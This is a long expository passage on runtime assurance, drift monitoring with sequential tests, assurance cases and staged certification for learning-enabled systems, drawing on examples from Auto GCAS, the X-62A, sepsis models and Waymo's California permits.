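The US Air Force has relied on runtime assurance for more than a decade, with human pilots as the unverified controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16 fighters in late 2014. In May 2016, as Hobbs and colleagues recount, a student pilot over Arizona turned at nearly nine times the force of gravity and passed out. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

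Auto GCAS follows the Simplex design. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre. Pilots can interrupt it or turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that the system would not annoy pilots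 if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to recover.

Because the manoeuvre never varies, the Air Force could test it heavily. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of development flights. Nobody could test every pilot's habits or every version of a learning controller that thoroughly.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Both organizations have an interest in the system's success, since the laboratory helped develop it and Lockheed Martin makes the aircraft, but a pilot regaining consciousness at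 3,000 feet is fairly direct evidence that it works. The record supports using a fixed limit against one hazard, but it doesn't show that a similar system could contain every kind of mistake a machine-learned pilot might make.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The Air Force has tested learned pilots in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flight tests at the base in December 2022, in which the agents fought simulated opponents, some at long range and some in dogfights. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, or update an agent with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours. An official credited this speed to the aircraft's safety trip system, which can disengage an agent. Each new agent's permission to fly rested largely on the protections around it,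 so the Air Force did not have to establish the agent's safety from scratch.

In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the agent, but they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme, which the school ran with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, included 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) dates these flights from December 2022 to September 2023, so they overlap with the 12 earlier ones.

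That record is encouraging but provides little statistical evidence. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with one unchanged agent, the absence of a disengagement would show only that the chance of needing one was probably below 13% per flight. In fact, the developers trained the agents on the ground and repeatedly updated them between flights, which is versioned updating. None of the published accounts describes an agent that learned in the air.

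*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed what the X-62A had not yet covered: real-world sensors, contested environments and opponents that do not cooperate. The Air Force has since added a real infrared sensor, and D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that agents used its data to carry out 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. Bennet (2026), in Executive Gov, says the aircraft follows AI commands within limits that its users set. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

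A separate experiment tested the limits themselves. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted the X-62A with a filter based on barrier functions and flew 14 test scenarios in five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter blends two commands:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

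The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The weight λ is the share of the command that comes from the backup, and it depends on the margin that would remain if the aircraft began that turn immediately. The weight is close to zero when the margin is large and reaches one at the limit.

The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and on the permitted side of a virtual boundary, even when the pilot rolled hard towards it. The force on the pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumed. A wider margin would have kept the force within the limit. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed slightly as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, which is fair for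 altitude and position but generous for the force limit.

A hostile human pilot is a good test of a filter that should work no matter who gives the commands. But the Air Force would still need to repeat the experiment with a learned controller, which can change its commands much faster than a person can move a stick.

### Wrong measurements

A filter acts on sensor readings. Suppose the range sensor on the robot near the wall reads 0.6 m too long. The filter lets the robot advance until the reading falls to 0.5 m, but the robot touches the wall when the reading is still 0.6 m. The contact is gentle because the speed cap is 0.1 m/s by then, but the robot has broken the limit without the filter detecting a problem.

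Auto GCAS has a similar weakness because, according to AFRL, it relies on satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. A faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The designers therefore made the system stay inactive when it detects a failure in any part it depends on, which prevents such a manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected.

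The problem is harder for driverless cars because their monitor needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually come from a neural network. If the learning controller uses the same network and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will miss the pedestrian too. Running two copies of the network does not help, because both make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design from control to perception and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want perception software to report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, so that the monitor can respond cautiously.

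Using neural networks for perception also complicates approval. If a developer retrains the network that feeds data to the monitor, the monitor's behaviour changes even though its own code does not. Approval based on a fixed limit has to cover everything the limit depends on, including the sensors and the software that interprets their data.

### Wrong models of the machine

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) stress in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a mathematical guarantee applies to a model, not to the actual machine. The wall example assumed that the robot can change speed instantly. If it can slow down by only 0.5 m/s each second, it needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, but the wall is 2 m away. The robot hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s, even though the filter applied its rule correctly throughout. To keep the half-metre distance, the filter should have capped the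 speed at √(2 × 0.5 × 1.5), or about 1.2 m/s.

Designers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst case within a stated range. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that permit only commands that are safe under every disturbance up to a fixed size. A wider range gives more protection but makes the machine slower and more cautious, and the guarantee still fails if a disturbance exceeds the range.

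Wear can push a machine outside that range. A filter that is accurate for new brakes may be wrong for old ones, so a fixed limit can become outdated just as a frozen model can, and the operator needs an alarm for when this happens. The filter could instead relearn how the machine behaves as it ages, as Ren and colleagues' drone does when it corrects its physics model in flight. But the limit would then also depend on learning during operation, and the regulator would again be approving something that changes.

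### No safe fallback

Simplex needs a backup that works from every state the machine may enter. A warehouse robot can stop, and an aircraft can fly in circles until it runs low on fuel. A car can usually stop too, but not safely on a railway crossing. An artificial pancreas can stop giving insulin for a while, but a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without it for long. Nobody had practised recovering the X-15 from its spin, so a monitor that detected the danger would have had no proven manoeuvre to switch to.

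Protections can also conflict. An aircraft close to both the ground and a restricted area may have to enter the area to avoid a crash, so the designer must decide which limit takes priority. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a conflict in a driverless car. Its planner set a tight turn, but a separate component restricted steering at low speed to protect the mechanism. The car could not turn sharply enough and drifted towards a concrete barrier, so the safety system braked, which restricted the steering even more. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection, although each component was working as its designer intended.

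### Rules that nobody can measure

A filter can enforce only limits that software can calculate, such as "stay 0.5 m from the wall". Before it can enforce "drive considerately", someone has to turn that into measurable quantities, and if they choose the quantities poorly, the filter will permit inconsiderate driving. The algorithms of Thomas and colleagues have the same limitation, since the user has to define the unwanted behaviour as a number. The law on whom soldiers may attack is even harder to express this way because it depends on judgements about context and proportion.

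Even precise rules can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite two driving handbooks from Singapore, one of which advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while the other forbids crossing a double white line. If a badly parked car blocks most of a lane beside such a line, a driverless car has to break one of the rules or wait. A human driver would probably check for traffic and cross the line. A designer who wants the filter to allow this has to specify how much clear road is enough, and the regulator has to approve that number before the car encounters the situation.

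## Detecting harmful change in operation

A runtime limit can stop a single dangerous action, but it cannot detect that a sepsis alarm has started missing one patient in ten instead of one in twenty, because each missed patient looks much like those it missed before. An operator can detect this kind of decline only by following many cases, and then has to decide how much evidence justifies restricting the system or switching it off.

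### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Input monitoring compares the data a system now receives with the data used to approve it. It does not require knowing the correct answers, so it can raise an alarm within hours, but it cannot show whether a change is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only one distortion, moving the digit within the image, consistently reduced accuracy, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. An alarm that responded to any change in the images would have sounded for the harmless distortions too. Input monitoring also misses concept drift, in which familiar inputs start to require different answers.

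Output monitoring tracks the system's predictions or actions. A daily count of alerts would have revealed the jump in the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in early 2020, but not whether the extra alerts were correct. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a more sensitive method on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks, and their detector compared the model's predictions for different groups of patients. The detector found no shift after two hospitals upgraded a blood test for heart damage. It did find one when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. The detector found no effect of COVID-19 when it pooled the whole pandemic period, but it found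 a clear shift in April 2020 when it used a 14-day window.

An output monitor can also check for signs of failure during a task. *CURA* (2026) describes one for language-model agents that operate ordinary computer software. With false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught about 24% of the failed ones. Raising the limit to 20% increased that to 56%, which still left almost half the failures undetected.

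Outcome monitoring compares predictions with what happened. It is the most direct of these methods and the only one that can expose a system that was poor from the start. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recounts that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before an outside study at one large academic centre found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. A monitor that only compared the model's present and past behaviour could have found no problem.

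The result still depends on the measure. In a simulation in *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026), a model's AUC stayed near 0.83 for a year while the average error in its predicted probabilities rose from 0.02 to 0.12. A measure can also change when the model has not become worse. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) examines models that predict which American mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, and the predictions look too low even if the model still picks out the right borrowers. Xu therefore took the number of early repayments each month as given and examined only which loans were repaid. For a model retrained every year, simulations that held the relation between score and repayment constant reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in AUC from 2004 to 2015. The estimate is uncertain (95% interval 57% to 100%), but a lender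 who investigated every dip would probably have spent most of that effort on chance and changes in the mix of loans.

### Repeated significance tests

An ordinary significance test keeps to its stated error rate only if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Each repeat adds to the risk of a false alarm. At a 5% error rate, testing each month's new cases separately gives about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

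Pooling all the cases so far and testing again each month slows the rise in the chance of a false alarm, because successive tests share most of their data. The chance still rises, though, and with enough tests a false alarm becomes practically certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with a test designed for a 10% error rate. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, but soon exceeded that when they checked repeatedly as data arrived.

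The operator could divide the permitted error among the tests, as the stricter policies for approving updates do. This is valid, but it ignores the overlap between the tests and makes each one stricter than necessary, so real deterioration takes longer to detect.

A sequential test avoids the problem by keeping a running measure of evidence, which the operator may check after every case. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains such tests as a form of betting. A bettor starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets against the claim that the system is performing acceptably. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable and the bettor is unlikely ever to become rich, so a large fortune is evidence that the claim is false.

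### A worked example

Suppose the approval permits an error rate of 2%, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 5%. For each case with a known right answer, the operator divides the probability of the result at a 5% error rate by its probability at 2%:

error: 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5

correct: 0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.969

The evidence starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 2.5, each correct case multiplies it by 0.969, and the alarm sounds if it reaches 20. Four errors in a row would trigger it, since 2.5⁴ is about 39. One error in 20 cases raises the evidence by about 38%, whereas one error in 50 cases cuts it almost in half.

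If the true error rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95 / 0.98) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

The evidence therefore has an expected value of 1 however many cases the operator checks. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a bettor who stopped there would finish with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every case for years. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, also holds at error rates below 2%, where the bets lose on average.

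If the true error rate has risen to 5%, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.05 × ln 2.5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.98) ≈ 0.0163

per case. The alarm requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so detection takes roughly 185 labelled cases on average. The exact figure is nearer 200, because the last error usually carries the evidence past 20. A hospital with 60 relevant patients a year would need more than three years.

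A larger rise is easier to detect. At an error rate of 10%, the alarm sounds after about 50 cases. But at 3%, one and a half times the approved limit, the evidence tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound, because the data fit a rate of 2% better than 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method doesn't require choosing a single alternative. It calculates a lower bound on the current error rate that remains valid at every check, and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

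A long good record also slows the test. After 500 cases at a 2% error rate, the evidence will typically have fallen to about 0.002. If the rate then jumps to 5%, the evidence will take around 560 more cases to reach 20 and trigger the alarm. The operator can start an additional test every month and respond to whichever reaches the threshold first, but this weakens the guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 20 months, and the probability of ever having one is no longer limited to 5%.

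Xu applied a related method, with monthly restarts, to the mortgage data. For a model frozen in 2015, the method signalled in April 2018 that the relation between scores and early repayment had weakened. A separate test of whether the relation had fallen below the tolerated strength never raised an alarm, so there was no strong evidence that the change was large enough to require action.

### When the assumptions fail

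The worked example treats errors as independent, so if one faulty sensor causes ten errors in an afternoon, the calculation counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Other sequential tests similarly assume that the order of cases carries no information unless something has changed.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested this assumption for software that continually corrects frozen forecasting models. They ran the software on five real data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic, without adding any errors. The textbook guarantee would allow about seven of the 135 runs to raise an alarm, but all 135 did. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since real data can drift, but all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift also raised alarms. When Han and Qu fed the monitor independent random scores instead, at most one run in 60 did. The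 scores had lost their independence because the software was adapting as it ran, so the guarantee may fail for the systems that most need monitoring.

The software also reacted to each alarm by adapting more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the forecasting error twelve times as large as without the monitor. An operator should therefore test an alarm on data known to be sound before relying on it, and find out how much damage the automatic response would do if the alarm were false.

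### Late and missing labels

Outcome monitoring can't detect a harmful change until the outcomes occur. Scotland's national health service scores nearly every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, so nobody can fully judge the scores issued in May until the following May. The delay may do little harm in this case. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a model once, as of May 2014, and found no significant loss of accuracy at test dates up to May 2017.

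A sequential test can accept labels late and in batches without raising more false alarms, but the delay adds to the detection time. If the test needs 185 labels and each takes a month to arrive, the system keeps making mistakes for a month longer than it would if labels arrived immediately.

Missing labels are harder to deal with because they are rarely missing at random. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks of two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicted readmission, but the centre's records might not include readmissions to other hospitals. Doctors also tend to order a definitive test for patients a model has flagged. If the model wrongly clears a patient, the hospital may never learn of the mistake, and the recorded error rate will be too low.

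A partial remedy is to have experts label a random sample of all cases, including those the system cleared. Because this is expensive, an operator might label a small sample routinely and a larger one when an input or output monitor detects a change.

### Decisions that change the data

Successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, which distorts both performance monitoring and what a model learns from the records. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop septic shock without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 cases. Only 20 of the flagged patients develop septic shock, so the share of correct alarms appears to fall from 50% to 20%, although the model predicts as well as before.

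*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) estimated the size of this effect by simulation. When a model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the relative error was about 40% in its measured sensitivity and about 65% in its measured share of correct alarms. An operator who trusted those figures might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

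The opposite error is also possible. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a certain kind of patient with lung failure. The hospital reserves a form of life support for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients do not receive it and die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can keep its accuracy after deployment while its use harms patients, and that a fall in accuracy can be a sign of benefit.

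Predictive policing is a documented case outside medicine. Police forces use software to choose which areas to patrol, then update it with the crimes that patrols discover. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) reports earlier empirical work showing that such systems can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate, and proves why with a mathematical model. In a simplified version, two districts have equal crime, but past records show 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. If the software always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded arrests, the next 100 arrests all happen there, and that district's share of the total rises from 60% to 80%. Judged by these records, the software appears to be getting more accurate. Ensign and Friedler found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but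 cannot remove it unless the data the software receives is also corrected.

To measure such a system properly, an operator must estimate what would have happened without its influence. The most reliable way is to withhold its output in randomly chosen cases, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically doubtful once the system is part of standard care. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests setting aside a limited batch of cases at regular intervals to test whether predictions are altering outcomes. The alternative is statistical adjustment, which Ansari and colleagues used in simulations to recover the true accuracy by subtracting the estimated effect of the extra treatment. This correction fails if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

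*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to monitor a simulated model that predicts hospital readmission. Doctors used the model's predictions to decide who should have a follow-up appointment. A monitor that ignored this influence was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but among the slowest in some other situations. The best of the methods that accounted for this influence checked whether the predicted risks had become too extreme for any group of patients. Randomising the appointments sped up detection only when the change affected patients who had an appointment, since doctors seldom gave appointments without randomisation.

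### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

An alarm is useful only if someone has worked out what it implies for the system's approval. One place to record this is an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case divides that conclusion into narrower claims, such as "the brakes stop the car within 40 metres on a wet road", and links each to its evidence.

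Developers traditionally complete the assurance case, the argument that a system is safe, before deployment. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on automated driving, proposes reviewing it continually against "operational risk indicators". These cover the environment, the technical system, its interactions with people, and the assurance case itself. For each claim in the case, the developer states how far the indicators may move before the claim no longer holds, and which events require a review. For example, if human operators start to intervene more often, driving conditions may have changed.

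Part of such a case for a sepsis alarm might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the approval tests | Share of patients flagged over 14 days | Twice the share at approval | Experts label a random sample of recent cases |
| The error rate is at most 2% | Sequential test on all labelled cases | Evidence of 20 | Roll back if an update caused the rise, otherwise suspend |
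| The error rate is at most 2% on each of ten wards | A separate sequential test for each ward | Evidence of 200 | Switch the alarm off on that ward |
| Nurses respond in time | Median response time over a week | 15 minutes | Review staffing and the number of alarms |

The threshold for individual wards is higher because each of the ten tests could raise a false alarm. At a threshold of 200, each ward has at most a 0.5% chance of ever raising one, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the ten wards at or below 5%. But each ward then needs about 325 labelled cases, all from its own patients, to detect a rise to 5%.

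The first row calls for investigation rather than suspension because a change in the number of alarms does not by itself show that the system is inaccurate. The evidence must also refer to the right version. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving version numbers to the specifications that connect a system's components, and revising those specifications as evidence from operation accumulates.

Burton and McDermid knew of no public data showing that car makers monitored their assurance cases in this way. Hospitals have published more, but most studies of drift use historical research data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* identifies only a few recent reports on monitoring in live use. The statistical methods have therefore been tested more than organisations' ability to act on the alarms.

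### Restriction, rollback and suspension

Restricting a system's use suits a fault that appears only under certain conditions. If a driverless car's cameras perform poorly in heavy rain, the operator can remove heavy rain from the car's operating domain and keep the car in service on dry days. Burton and McDermid also mention more frequent maintenance, which other industries use when they suspect a new hazard.

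Rolling back to an earlier version is appropriate when an update introduced the fault. If the environment has changed instead, the earlier version may be even less suited to it. The operator also needs a stored copy that still works with the surrounding software, and should have practised switching to it. After a rollback, the sequential test has to restart at 1, because the accumulated evidence concerns the version the operator removed.

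A system that learns in operation is harder to roll back because it has no releases to return to. The operator has to save copies at intervals and choose one from before the fault appeared. If detection takes 185 labelled cases, yesterday's copy probably contains the same fault, so the saved copies must go back at least as far as the likely detection delay.

Suspension is the safest response only if people can manage without the system, as the University of Michigan's staff had to when the university paused its sepsis alerts. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, proposes that hospitals set thresholds in advance for requiring more human review or temporarily ceasing to use a model's recommendations. This makes it harder for a hospital to explain away bad results later, and gives providers specific criteria to include in the monitoring plan that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires.

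Retraining may restore performance after any of these measures. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining their model whenever the detector signalled a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a later review, gives the gain in AUC as 0.44. This is hard to believe, because AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. The review also warns that if developers mistake a change in the kind of patients for a change in how common the disease is, their correction can make the predicted probabilities less accurate. A retrained model therefore needs the same tests as any other update before it replaces the version that caused the alarm.

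## Expanding or withdrawing permission in stages

If an operator removes heavy rain from a driverless car's operating domain, someone eventually has to decide what evidence would justify restoring it. A regulator faces a similar question when a company wants to enter a new city or start driving at night. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general procedure for answering it. Under dynamic certification, the regulator approves a set of use and context pairs and keeps revising the set as evidence comes in.

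*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, gives the example of a drone that is first permitted to fly over rural areas in daylight. If it performs well there, the regulator may also permit night flights or flights over more densely populated areas. The regulator can withdraw any of these permissions if performance declines or a new risk appears.

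The 2022 proposal borrows from drug regulation, where the FDA first approves a drug for narrow uses under close supervision and broadens the approval as evidence of safety grows. A change control plan for a medical device does the reverse, letting the device change while its intended use stays fixed, whereas dynamic certification allows both to change.

### Three stages of testing

The developer starts by describing the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each context, and the variations it should withstand. For a delivery drone, the variations might include wind and a weak radio signal. The developer can revise any part of this description later. Bakirtzis and colleagues want regulators involved while the design is still on paper, because changes are cheapest then.

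Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or another tightly controlled setting. The developer checks that the modules work together as intended and builds a mathematical model of the system in its surroundings. With the model, the developer can find some problems before any hardware exists, such as a location where a drone would get stuck.

In transitional testing, the system operates in the real world under close control, for example in a large industrial park with little traffic. Testers put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails. They respond to the failures by changing a module, ruling out a context or making the model more detailed.

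Confirmatory testing puts the system into service with no restrictions beyond those in its certificate. Monitoring is heavy at first and decreases as evidence builds up. The testing measures reliability and whether users agree with the system's criteria for success. For example, a drone that leaves every parcel within a metre of the door may meet its specification but disappoint customers whose parcels are left in the rain.

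A system goes back a stage when testing undermines an earlier assumption. If the radio fails more often than the model assumed, the developer returns to early-phase testing with a corrected model. If customers object to wet parcels, the developer has to redefine success. Bakirtzis and colleagues say that regulators will need clear thresholds for widening or restricting permission, but don't supply any. The sequential tests used in monitoring could provide some, at least for failures that happen often enough to be counted.

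### The drone and the delivery robot

The 2022 paper works through a case in which a drone and a wheeled robot deliver parcels in the same area. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it must land where it is. An incident occurs if the landed drone and the robot occupy the same place.

The model represents the area as a grid in which each square stands for a road intersection. It tracks the drone's position, the robot's position and the state of the connection. The robot moves at random, because the drone's designer doesn't control it. Two probabilities describe the connection:

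p₁ = the chance, at each step, that a flying drone loses its connection

p₂ = the chance, at each step, that a grounded drone regains it

The requirement is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

¬Crash U Goal

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula means "no crash until the goal is reached", with no deadline for reaching it. The drone can fail by landing in the robot's square or by never delivering the parcel.

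Models that combine chance with choices in this way are called Markov decision processes. Here p₁ and p₂ remain adjustable because nobody has measured them yet. Given values for both, a program called Storm finds the flying strategy most likely to meet the requirement and calculates its chance of doing so.

The designer might at first assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal, since both depend on signal strength. If so, the best strategy succeeds at least about 93% of the time. Bakirtzis and colleagues use this figure only to illustrate the method. A real delivery service could hardly accept seven failures in every hundred flights.

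The assumption of equality is more generous than it looks. For each step in the air, the drone makes p₁ forced landings on average, and each landing lasts an average of 1/p₂ steps. Therefore

steps on the ground per step in the air = p₁ × 1/p₂ = p₁/p₂

If the two probabilities are equal, this ratio is always 1, because in the model a poor connection causes more landings but also makes each one shorter. In reality, a weak signal would probably make the connection easier to lose and harder to regain. With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.05, the drone spends three steps on the ground for each step in the air, which gives the robot three times as long to run into it.

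If transitional or confirmatory testing shows that the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, differ, the 93% figure no longer applies. The designer then returns to early-phase testing with a model that varies p₁ and p₂ separately and produces a chart of the chance of success for every combination. A delivery without incident is likely under some combinations, while others make a forced landing, which counts as an incident, more likely.

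The designer can use this chart to set a condition for permission, which in the example is that p₁ must not exceed 0.15. The current design might meet this limit in a suburb but not in a city, where concrete and steel weaken the signal. The regulator could then permit suburban deliveries while the company fits a better radio or arranges for more signal towers in the city. Given the ratio above, a complete condition would presumably also set a minimum for p₂.

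A limit on lost connections is easier to check than a limit on collisions, because connections fail often enough to measure. By the rule of three, 20 steps without a loss would show with 95% confidence that p₁ is at most 0.15. If the drone lost its connection in a tenth of all steps, about 150 steps would be enough to show the same. Both figures assume that losses are independent, which they are not if one tower block causes most of them.

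The result changes if the drone can land on roofs that the robot can't reach, because it can then wait on one until it can cross safely to the next. Bakirtzis and colleagues report that this strategy succeeds whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, though a drone that never regained its signal would presumably stay on its roof. The guarantee is now stronger in the city, even though the signal is weaker there. However, the drone may have to wait a very long time for the robot to leave the delivery point, and because the formula has no deadline, a parcel that arrives the next day counts as a success. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest adding battery charge to the model, which could again change where the drone may fly.

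### Permits for driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already grants permission in steps, though without formal models of this kind. In 2018 it gave Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, the state's first permit to test on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with 65 mph limits, by day and by night. A company also needs a deployment permit to offer driverless rides to the public.

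The DMV has since widened Waymo's operating domain several times. It approved one expansion of the deployment area in March 2025 and another in November 2025, which added San Diego, Sacramento and other parts of the state. The November approval also allowed a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo then had to ask a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

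The November approval changed the context and the vehicle at the same time. If an Ojai performed badly in Sacramento, investigators would have to work out whether the streets or the car had caused the problem. Adding one at a time would make the evidence easier to interpret, but it would take longer.

California can also narrow permission quickly. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes new rules that let emergency officials order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. If the cars do not comply, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also strengthen the safety criteria for permits and require companies to report more data.

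### Waymo's suspension from freeways

In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway trips to ordinary passengers. The company halted these trips the following May because its cars had driven into construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo then filed a software recall for 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

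California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless rides and testing on all the state's freeways, starting 11 November. It called the company's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety, citing cars that had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

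Waymo said that the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in other states. Dnistran notes in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that the order did not apply there. Waymo's cars continued to make more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

The DMV withdrew permission for one context in which the cars had failed and left permission for the others in place, which is close to what Bakirtzis and colleagues had in mind. It can also withdraw more. The California State Assembly records that another company, Cruise, lost both its deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing.

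The case also shows how hard it is to judge a repair. Waymo's cars were entering construction zones again just over three months after freeway rides resumed. Under the three-stage scheme, the cars would have gone back to transitional testing after the earlier failures, and testers could have arranged cones, barriers and machinery on a closed road to confuse them. A good record on open freeways is weaker evidence of a repair than passing such tests, because a car can drive for weeks without encountering a badly marked closure.

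### UN rules on updates and automated driving

A permit for a particular place doesn't settle what happens when the car's software changes. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in much of the world outside the United States. It requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer must apply to extend the approval or obtain a new one. If an update fails during installation, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

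Regulation 156 therefore suits software that is updated in versions but not software that learns while in use. It also deals with how companies manage updates, leaving other rules to set how well a car must drive.

In *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, Kusnirakova and Buhnova reviewed standards that international bodies had issued or reconfirmed between 2016 and 2022. Only seven of them had measures for updating a certified vehicle without repeating the whole certification.

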